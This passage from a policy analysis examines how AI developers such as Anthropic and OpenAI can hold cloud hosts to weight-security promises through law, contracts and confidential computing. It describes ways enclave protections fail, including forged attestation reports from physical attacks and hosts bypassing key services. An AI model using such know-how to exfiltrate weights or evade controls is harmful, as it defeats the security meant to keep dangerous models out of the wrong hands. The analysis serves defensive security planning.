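Private groups can use the same law, within limits. In November 2026, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, asking a court to restrain them (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Google and SpaceX also supply computing to Anthropic, but the plaintiffs are suing them as developers of frontier AI. Amazon and Microsoft are not defendants. To succeed, private plaintiffs normally have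 to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful conduct, which would be difficult for a group that only fears a theft of weights.

### Two documents, two sets of promises

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a compliance framework for regulators alongside an older voluntary policy. The criticism of this arrangement is that a company can promise the public more in its voluntary policy than it commits to in the framework the state enforces. For example, a developer could tell the public that its hosts must match its own security, leave hosts out of the compliance framework, and argue that breaking the promise violates no law.

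SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the clause on third-party environments from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its statutory framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so in its view this rule did not apply, and its changelog did not mention the removal.

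The companies respond that a voluntary policy can go further than the law because it is voluntary. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it published its compliance framework in December 2025. If every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would lose a statement of what the company believes it should do. The history of Anthropic's policy gives this some support, because its firmest promise about partners dates from 2023, when no state could have fined it for breaking one. But Anthropic has since dropped that promise from the voluntary policy too, so keeping that policy separate from the compliance framework has not preserved the more ambitious text, at least for hosts.

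A developer may not be able to keep its voluntary framework entirely separate from the one SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework fit that definition fairly well, and the Attorney General could argue that a company cannot escape the law by calling one of its frameworks voluntary. The company would reply that SB 53 requires only one framework and that it has published that one. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

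SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that its partners had equivalent controls when it knew they did not, it could not defend itself by pointing to its separate compliance framework. But a developer does not violate the ban by openly withdrawing a promise about its hosts, or by never making one.

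## Holding a larger partner to its contract

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a joint Deployment Safety Board would review the most capable models before release. In 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. This account comes from Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker*.

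OpenAI does not seem to have treated this as a serious breach. Tasha McCauley, one of its directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft's account of its tests in India changed. In February 2023, after a journalist's disturbing exchange with the new Bing chatbot made the front page of *The New York Times*, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Semafor quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

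Neither company appears to have announced any penalty, and they later did much more business together. OpenAI committed in October 2025 to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts.

The episode is the nearest precedent for a host ignoring a safety rule it has agreed to, although it concerned the release of a model and nobody has suggested that the weights leaked. Microsoft must have had a working copy of GPT-4, so its staff could use the model without OpenAI's help. OpenAI could only object, and any objection would have been to its main investor and supplier of computing. The test came to light partly because the public could talk to the chatbot, whereas nobody outside would notice if a host stopped guarding a server room properly.

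### What Anthropic disclosed about its hosts

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its suppliers to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and the amendments that followed are the best public evidence of how much a developer depends on its hosts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums as of early November.

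| Host | Anthropic's commitment | Financial ties | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owns shares, up to 14.99 per cent; offers up to $20 billion more | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Owns shares, up to 12 per cent; has lent money; offers up to $15 billion more | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
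| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Owns shares | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to remedy; can also cancel some undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | None that Zinner mentions | 90 days' notice by either side, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

These are only the largest contracts. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion by 10 November, nearly all of it for computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the total is in arrangements that include termination rights or depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

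The three big cloud companies also sell Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that their marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. So a dispute with Amazon over a server room would be a dispute with a company that hosts Anthropic's models, owns shares in Anthropic and is one of the main sellers of Claude.

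Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", according to passages of the prospectus quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It also warned that suppliers could put their own need for computing first. These warnings concern commercial plans and capacity, and don't address whether a host's engineers could copy Claude.

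The contracts that might settle that question are not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with the prospectus. They include two office leases, a lease of chips and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, with many of the commercial terms blacked out. None of the exhibits is a cloud hosting contract, so investors cannot read Anthropic's terms with the companies that hold its weights.

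Even the list of suppliers is incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides disclosed by name. Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, named Anthropic in its filings, but Anthropic did not name Akamai. The public cannot tell whether that deal involves any weights.

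Less is known about OpenAI, which has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI, most with no disclosed cancellation terms.

### Writing a framework into a contract

Anthropic's policy requires only that an officer review major contracts for consistency with the policy. A developer that wanted to bind a host to its framework would start with a security schedule, a contract annex listing the controls the host must maintain.

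A workable contract schedule would fix the security levels in advance. For example, the host could promise protections equivalent to RAND's SL3 in certain buildings and agree a price for raising them to SL4 if a future model needs it. The simplest schedule would require the host to meet whatever the developer's framework requires, but no sensible host would sign that, because the developer can change its framework without the host's consent and the host would have to pay for the changes.

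The contract would also have to be more exact than the frameworks are. If it barred technicians from working alone near the servers and the door recorded each entry, a developer could easily prove a breach to an arbitrator. Anthropic dropped its lists of controls from its policy in 2024, but it would need such a list in a contract.

A schedule of required controls matters more because Anthropic can leave its three largest cloud contracts only after a serious breach. If a contract doesn't mention technicians working alone, a host that allows it hasn't breached the contract. Even with a schedule, the host gets a chance to fix a breach. That is fair when a camera breaks, but nothing can undo the theft of weights, although a host could argue that it remedied its breach by changing the lock. A careful developer would want the contract to state that a theft made possible by a missing control counts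 as a breach the host cannot cure.

None of this helps a developer that cannot find out what happens inside the data centre. The obvious solution is a right to inspect, but AWS's standard terms rule that out. A host can fairly object that a data centre may also hold other customers' secrets, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both customers of all three big clouds. If inspectors give notice, staff may follow the rules only for the visit. Walking through the building also reveals little about the low-level software that starts the machines, which a dishonest host could use to copy the weights.

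An independent assessor would address some of these objections. An outside firm could examine the host's logs and buildings, keep what it learned about other customers confidential, and tell the developer only whether the host met the schedule. It would be hard to find a firm that neither company can influence. Anthropic requires that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company. An assessor of hosts would need the same independence from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and most of the large auditing and security firms do business with at least one of them. The developer and the host would also have to agree in advance to accept the assessor's findings, because otherwise either could still dispute whether the host had met the schedule.

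The term a host could most easily accept is a duty to tell the developer about a suspected breach within, say, 24 hours. Developers need this notice because those that signed the EU's code of practice have only five days to report a serious breach. But the duty would be hard to enforce against a host that found a problem and kept quiet. The developer would have to show that the host knew, and the evidence would probably come from the host's own records or from an employee willing to talk.

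A right to withdraw the weights would be of limited use. On rented servers, a developer can already delete its own files at any time. On a marketplace such as Bedrock, it would need Amazon to delete them and would have to trust Amazon that no copy remained. The developer would still be billed in both cases. A right to pay less while a building is below the security standard would be more valuable. Anthropic can already cancel parts of its Microsoft contract for capacity that Microsoft never delivers, so a developer could ask for insecure capacity to count as undelivered. The Google and Amazon minimums also allow "certain adjustments and exceptions", in Zinner's words. One of these might concern security, but the public details are not specific enough to tell.

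The remaining remedy is damages, but a developer would find it hard to prove what stolen weights were worth, and standard cloud terms exclude that loss. The two sides would do better to agree on a sum beforehand. Courts in the United States generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it looks like a punishment.

The price could also change automatically. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes from Anthropic instead of cash for chip rent, and Rijo reports that the notes carry 9 per cent interest if issued in normal conditions and 13 per cent if issued during a "Breach Period". A hosting contract could similarly include a discount that starts when the assessor finds a fault and ends when the host fixes it. Neither company would have to sue or threaten to leave. This seems the most practical remedy against a partner the developer depends on.

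### What a developer can threaten

Hosts own a good deal of Anthropic but have little say in how it is run. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and the founders' company controls 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Amazon therefore could not simply use its shareholding to block a claim against it.

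The hosts' leverage over Anthropic comes more from the money they have yet to provide. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in steps, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones in their contracts. If Anthropic moved its work elsewhere because of a security dispute, it might miss a milestone and have to wait for the money. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, which a long dispute with a marketplace could reduce. Amazon also has $6.2 billion of older loans outstanding. When they fall due, it can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

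Anthropic does have some leverage, though. It can afford lawyers: Mowshowitz found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, before the share sale in November brought in more. It has also spent years building software that sends each job to the cloud and type of chip that suit it best, so moving is technically much easier for Anthropic than for a company that relies on one supplier.

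But a developer leaving its host also needs spare machines, which software does not create. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, which largely explains why it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic was meeting demand rather than leaving a host, but the figures give some idea of what it costs to find a lot of capacity quickly.

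The SpaceX contracts are unusually easy for Anthropic to leave. From early 2027, it can give notice without proving that SpaceX did anything wrong. It would pay roughly $9.3 billion over the notice period, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, and could keep using the machines during that time. But SpaceX can also give notice, and it competes with Anthropic through its own AI models, so it may end the contracts if Anthropic complains about security.

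Anthropic's best threat may be to withhold its next model from a host's marketplace. A cloud company that could not offer the newest Claude would risk losing customers to one that could. Anthropic would also stand to lose a lot of money. Marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a month. Only part of that would be at stake with any one host, and some customers would follow Claude to another cloud. But the host can also sell its customers OpenAI's models, so each developer would be in a stronger position if the other asked for the same terms.

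All these threats are more effective before a contract is signed than after. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft run until 2033, and those to Amazon until 2036. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If a security scandal drove them away, Anthropic would still owe its hosts the minimum.

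Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has started to lease capacity in data centres that outside partners build and manage for it. Forlini describes this as a way to depend less on competitors, and puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. The data centre staff will still work for another company, so a security schedule will matter in these contracts too. But Anthropic can bargain more easily with a partner that has yet to win its business than with Amazon, which already has a ten-year commitment from it.

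### The price of leaving Amazon

A hypothetical case with rough figures shows which remedies Anthropic could realistically use. Suppose its $110 billion commitment to Amazon is spread evenly over ten years, or $11 billion a year. In April 2028, an assessor reports that technicians have been working alone in buildings that hold a tenth of Anthropic's capacity at Amazon. The contract, invented for this example, forbids this and sets damages at $500 million.

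That is a lot of money, but it is less than half of one per cent of the commitment, or about 17 days of average spending. Anthropic now has to decide what else to do.

| What Anthropic does | Calculation | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, and takes the damages | Agreed sum | It receives $500 million |
| Empties the buildings for three months and rents other machines at twice the price | $11 billion × 0.1 × 0.25 × 2 | $550 million |
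| Empties the buildings for three months and finds no other machines | $275 million of capacity × $2.07 of revenue per dollar of computing | About $570 million in lost revenue |
| Leaves Amazon, and an arbitrator finds no serious breach | Eight years × $11 billion | Up to $88 billion, plus the cost of moving |

The figure of $2.07 is Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion, divided by the $5.6 billion it spent on computing. It is crude, since some of that computing trained new models and earned nothing that quarter. The second row also assumes Anthropic still has to pay for the empty buildings. If its spending at Amazon were well above the minimum, it might be able to cut back without owing the difference, and moving would cost less.

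On these figures, damages would cover most of the cost of a temporary withdrawal, so Anthropic could reasonably threaten one. Leaving altogether would be harder to justify. Even if Anthropic's lawyers were 90 per cent sure of winning, the 10 per cent chance of losing would have an expected cost of $8.8 billion. If leaving cut the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would cost Anthropic $20 billion, leaving would be worth $1 billion to the company. Even if moving cost nothing, Anthropic would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of winning for leaving to be worthwhile ($1 billion ÷ $88 billion is about 1.1 per cent).

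The calculation includes only Anthropic's own losses. If a criminal group used the stolen weights to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people outside the contract. Anthropic wrote its safety framework because of such harms. A company that weighed them fully would be more willing to leave than these figures suggest, but a board that also answers to shareholders may not do so.

### Whether hosts already have reason enough to behave

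Arguably, a developer hardly needs these terms, because cloud companies depend on other businesses trusting them with their data, and a host that stole from a customer would ruin itself. Karnofsky made a similar argument in the dispute over Claude.

US trade-secret law adds to the risk, because it lets a developer sue whoever takes its weights, regardless of the hosting contract's terms. A court can award up to three times the loss if the theft was wilful and malicious, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Waymo, Google's driverless-car sister company, sued Uber in 2017 over files that an engineer had taken with him, and Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million.

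Ownership may be a stronger deterrent than either. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). If a leak cut the stake's value by 5 per cent, Amazon would lose about $9.5 billion, or 19 times the damages in the example. So even without a security schedule, Amazon has reason to prevent theft by anyone, including its own staff.

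Trade-secret law deals well with Habryka's scenario, in which an executive orders the theft, but much less well with carelessness, which seems the more likely problem. The law punishes people who take, use or disclose a secret. A host that merely fails to secure the weights has done none of these, and it may not be liable for a technician who steals them to sell. The owner of a secret must also have taken reasonable steps to protect it, so a developer that knew about the poor security and left its weights there would have given the defendant a useful defence.

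Deterrence also depends on somebody finding out. Waymo learned about Uber's design partly by luck, when a supplier mistakenly copied Waymo on an email. A company that ran a stolen model only inside its own research department might never be exposed by that kind of accident. Amazon's large stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to protect the weights, but also a reason to keep quiet about a leak, because its shares would lose value when the public heard. Anthropic now has a similar reason to keep quiet, since it has a share price of its own.

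Reputation and law therefore protect a developer fairly well against a host that would steal from it, but much less against a careless one. Leaving a careless host is too expensive to justify for anything short of a disaster, and a developer cannot seek damages if it does not know it has a claim. Contract terms that give an assessor access to the logs, and lower the developer's price when the assessor finds a fault, would cost both sides far less than ending the contract. It is not public whether Anthropic or OpenAI has obtained such terms from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

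## Enforcing security by encryption instead of by promise

A developer that cannot inspect its host's buildings might not need to if the host could store and run the weights but never read them. OpenAI proposed this in May 2024, when the first protected AI chips were coming onto the market. Under its proposal, weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and only chips belonging to authorised companies could decrypt them. OpenAI also wrote that unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians must not have access to the weights. Habryka and Karnofsky argued about much the same people eighteen months later. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and warned that its success was "far from given".

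*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how encryption could protect model weights even from the company hosting them. The host's machine must decrypt the weights to use them, but it does so only inside an enclave, an isolated part of the machine whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. The developer assumes that an attacker, who may be the host, controls everything outside the enclave.

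### From an encrypted file to a running model

The key reaches the machine in several steps, and at each one the developer depends on somebody.

| Step | What happens | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The developer encrypts the weights and copies the files to the host | Everyone who handled the weights before encryption |
| Start | The host starts the enclave, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside | The chip maker; the host too, if it designed the hardware |
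| Attestation | The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to this enclave | Whoever guards the hardware's signing keys |
| Key release | A key service checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs and, if both are right, sends the decryption key | Whoever runs the key service |
| Use | The enclave decrypts the weights and answers requests | The people who wrote and built the program, and the chip maker again |

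The host carries the messages between the enclave and the key service but cannot use them. The service encrypts its reply with the enclave's public key, and only a private key that never leaves the enclave can open it. If the host swaps in a program that saves a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes and the service does not send the key.

A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so the developer has to read the source code and confirm that the running version was built from it. On Bedrock, Amazon would have to show Anthropic the code of its serving software. Amazon would also want to check that code, because the program handles its customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both companies audit the source and build the program separately. If the two builds are identical, neither company has added anything that is not in the audited source.

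If someone finds a flaw in an old version of an approved program, the developer also has to remove that version's fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start the flawed version, receive the key and use the flaw to get at the weights.

### Who keeps the key

The easiest choice is the host's own key service, because it can often check attestation reports automatically. But the host could bypass the service's rules and use it to decrypt the weights, so the developer would still be relying on the host's promise not to. The arrangement still helps against a hacker who breaks into one server, though a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could give himself access by editing a single rule.

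The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, so that the host has no key to misuse. The developer then has to build a secure service and check the attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider both to be hard engineering tasks.

Another design runs the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It makes the key harder to steal, but it weakens the developer's control because the key sits on the host's machine. To be able to refuse a start, the developer would have to add something else, such as a requirement that the enclave get its approval each time.

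For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when someone needs to load the weights. That could suit a research model that a small team loads once a week, but it would suit Claude less well, because a popular model runs on many servers that may restart at any hour.

### Trusting the chip maker, and often the host

Even a developer that keeps the encryption key on its own systems relies on the company that made the chip. An attestation report is only as trustworthy as its signature, and anyone who steals the signing keys can forge a report. Some developers rely on the same company both to make the chip and to check the reports. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Cohere, which develops language models, uses an Intel service to check attestation reports for its encrypted hosting product, which can run on Intel's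 protected processors.

The host is often involved too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the confidential products of Azure and Google Cloud "essentially collaboration products between hardware vendors and cloud operators". *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, points out that a customer who wants protection from the cloud company itself needs to see the code that runs its virtual machines or supply its own.

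The problem is worse where the host designs the hardware. Amazon built the Nitro System, so a developer relying on a Nitro attestation is trusting Amazon's statement about its own machine. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from both companies. To defeat the protections on Intel and NVIDIA hardware in its data center, a dishonest host would need the chip makers' help or a flaw in their products, but it might need neither on hardware it designed itself.

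### The limits of protected hardware

A host also physically possesses the machine and can take it apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks that come with the hardware itself and remain even when the rest of the system is carefully designed.

In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone in possession of a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors and forge attestation reports, including reports for work on NVIDIA's protected chips. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks. A forged report can do more damage than a breach of one server, because the key service could then send the key to a machine with no protection.

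Protected hardware is therefore weakest against the attacker Habryka worried about, a host whose executives have ordered the theft. For SL4 and SL5, RAND asks for enclaves that resist physical attacks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders and other experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth among the most important goals in AI security, but it still has to be designed and built. Until such hardware exists, the developer also has to rely on cameras and on guards the host employs.

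### What hosts run today

As of late 2026, several companies sell AI services that run in protected hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud among those with services in production, and describes Azure's as a preview. Apple has extended its Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using protected Intel and NVIDIA hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. These services mainly protect users' data. A system can hide users' prompts without hiding the model's weights, or the reverse.

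On-premises Gemini is the clearest case of a leading developer hiding its weights from whoever holds the machine. Google and Dell advertise confidential computing and attestation for it. NVIDIA has published a design for the same purpose, in which the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights on a customer's site.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that its best models run this way at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, and OpenAI with Microsoft. They called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". The obstacles they mention include managing keys for very many machines and responding to a break-in when nobody may look inside the enclave.

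Anthropic's public plans give confidential computing little prominence. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company listed a feasibility study of "full adoption of confidential compute" among its candidate research projects. By April it had instead chosen one project that prototyped work under extreme security and another that checked that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. The second project can reveal that someone has tampered with a model, but not that someone has copied it. In October Anthropic (2026) added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, as it builds more data centres of its own. Its public goals still do not mention confidential computing, though it redacts part of the document.

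Loss of speed is now a weaker reason not to use confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running on one server with that protection on and off.

| Work | Output lost with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | About 1 to 3 per cent |
| Answering requests, standard software | 30 to 40 per cent |
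| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13 per cent |

If a developer spends $11 billion a year on chips like these, all of it to answer requests, a 3 per cent loss is worth $330 million a year and a 40 per cent loss $4.4 billion. A developer might accept the first for the sake of security, but would not accept the second. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single server, while the largest models can need several connected ones.

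### What the three frameworks require

None of the three safety frameworks appears to require any of this at a host. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4, where it is available. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet SL4 but does not commit to meeting it itself. OpenAI's promise to encrypt its weights does not cover weights in use.

Google may come closest to enforcing security by encryption. Gekker and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. But Google only recommends its security levels and sets no requirements for outside hosts.

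### Refusing a key instead of suing

A developer that relies on a contract has to discover a breach, prove it and persuade an arbitrator, whereas one that runs its own key service can act before any theft. Suppose a host runs a developer's model on 50,000 servers and installs altered software on 1,000 of them without telling the developer. When those servers restart, their software fingerprints no longer match the developer's approved list, so they don't receive the key to decrypt the weights. The developer loses 2 per cent of its capacity and knows which machines to ask the host about.

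Refusing a key does not affect weights that a machine has already decrypted. A developer could address this by writing the program to erase the weights unless the key service renews its permission every hour. The developer could also leave a host without worrying about whether the host kept a copy of the encrypted files, which are useless unless someone later steals the key or breaks the encryption.

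But a key service can respond only to what appears in the attestation report.

| What the host does wrong | Would the key service notice? |
|---|---|
| Changes the program that loads the weights | Yes, at the next start |
| Runs old firmware with a known flaw | Yes, if the report includes the version and the developer refuses old ones |
| Lets technicians work alone | No |
| Takes a server apart to read its memory | Not reliably |

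Encryption therefore replaces some of the promises in a hosting contract and leaves others as important as before, especially those about the building.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure's confidential AI service comes with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model and its software, and that outsiders can verify. A regulator could use a similar system to check a developer's claim about its hosts, instead of relying largely on the developer's own summary as it must now. The developer's log of every key it released would also be useful evidence after a theft, even if the host had kept no records.

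The regulator could not see a copy of the weights that the developer never registered. Valid reports from a thousand machines show that those machines run the approved program, but they don't reveal an unprotected copy on another machine. The EU's AI Office could compare the reports with the registry of locations that the code of practice requires, but it would still miss a copy that appeared in neither. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that using them to prove which model produced an answer slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

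### When the developer cannot afford to refuse

A cloud company that cannot read the weights can still switch off the servers, because it keeps the administrative controls that start, stop and reconfigure them. Holding the encryption keys gives the developer no power over those controls. If the developer refused to release a key during a dispute, the company could respond by withdrawing computing capacity that the developer needs for other work.

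Withholding the keys would also cost Anthropic as much as moving out. In the earlier example, replacing a tenth of its Amazon capacity for three months cost about $550 million. The key service would make the refusal immediate and hard to evade, but the host would know how much refusing cost Anthropic.

This matters most for routine changes. Suppose Amazon updates the firmware on half of Anthropic's servers one Friday to fix an urgent flaw. The fingerprints change, and Anthropic has to choose between approving software it has not examined and losing half its capacity at Amazon over the weekend. It would probably approve the software. After a few such updates, approval could become automatic, and the check would no longer protect much. A developer that relied on encryption would still want a contract that requires the host to show it each update in advance and says who pays for servers that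 fail the check.
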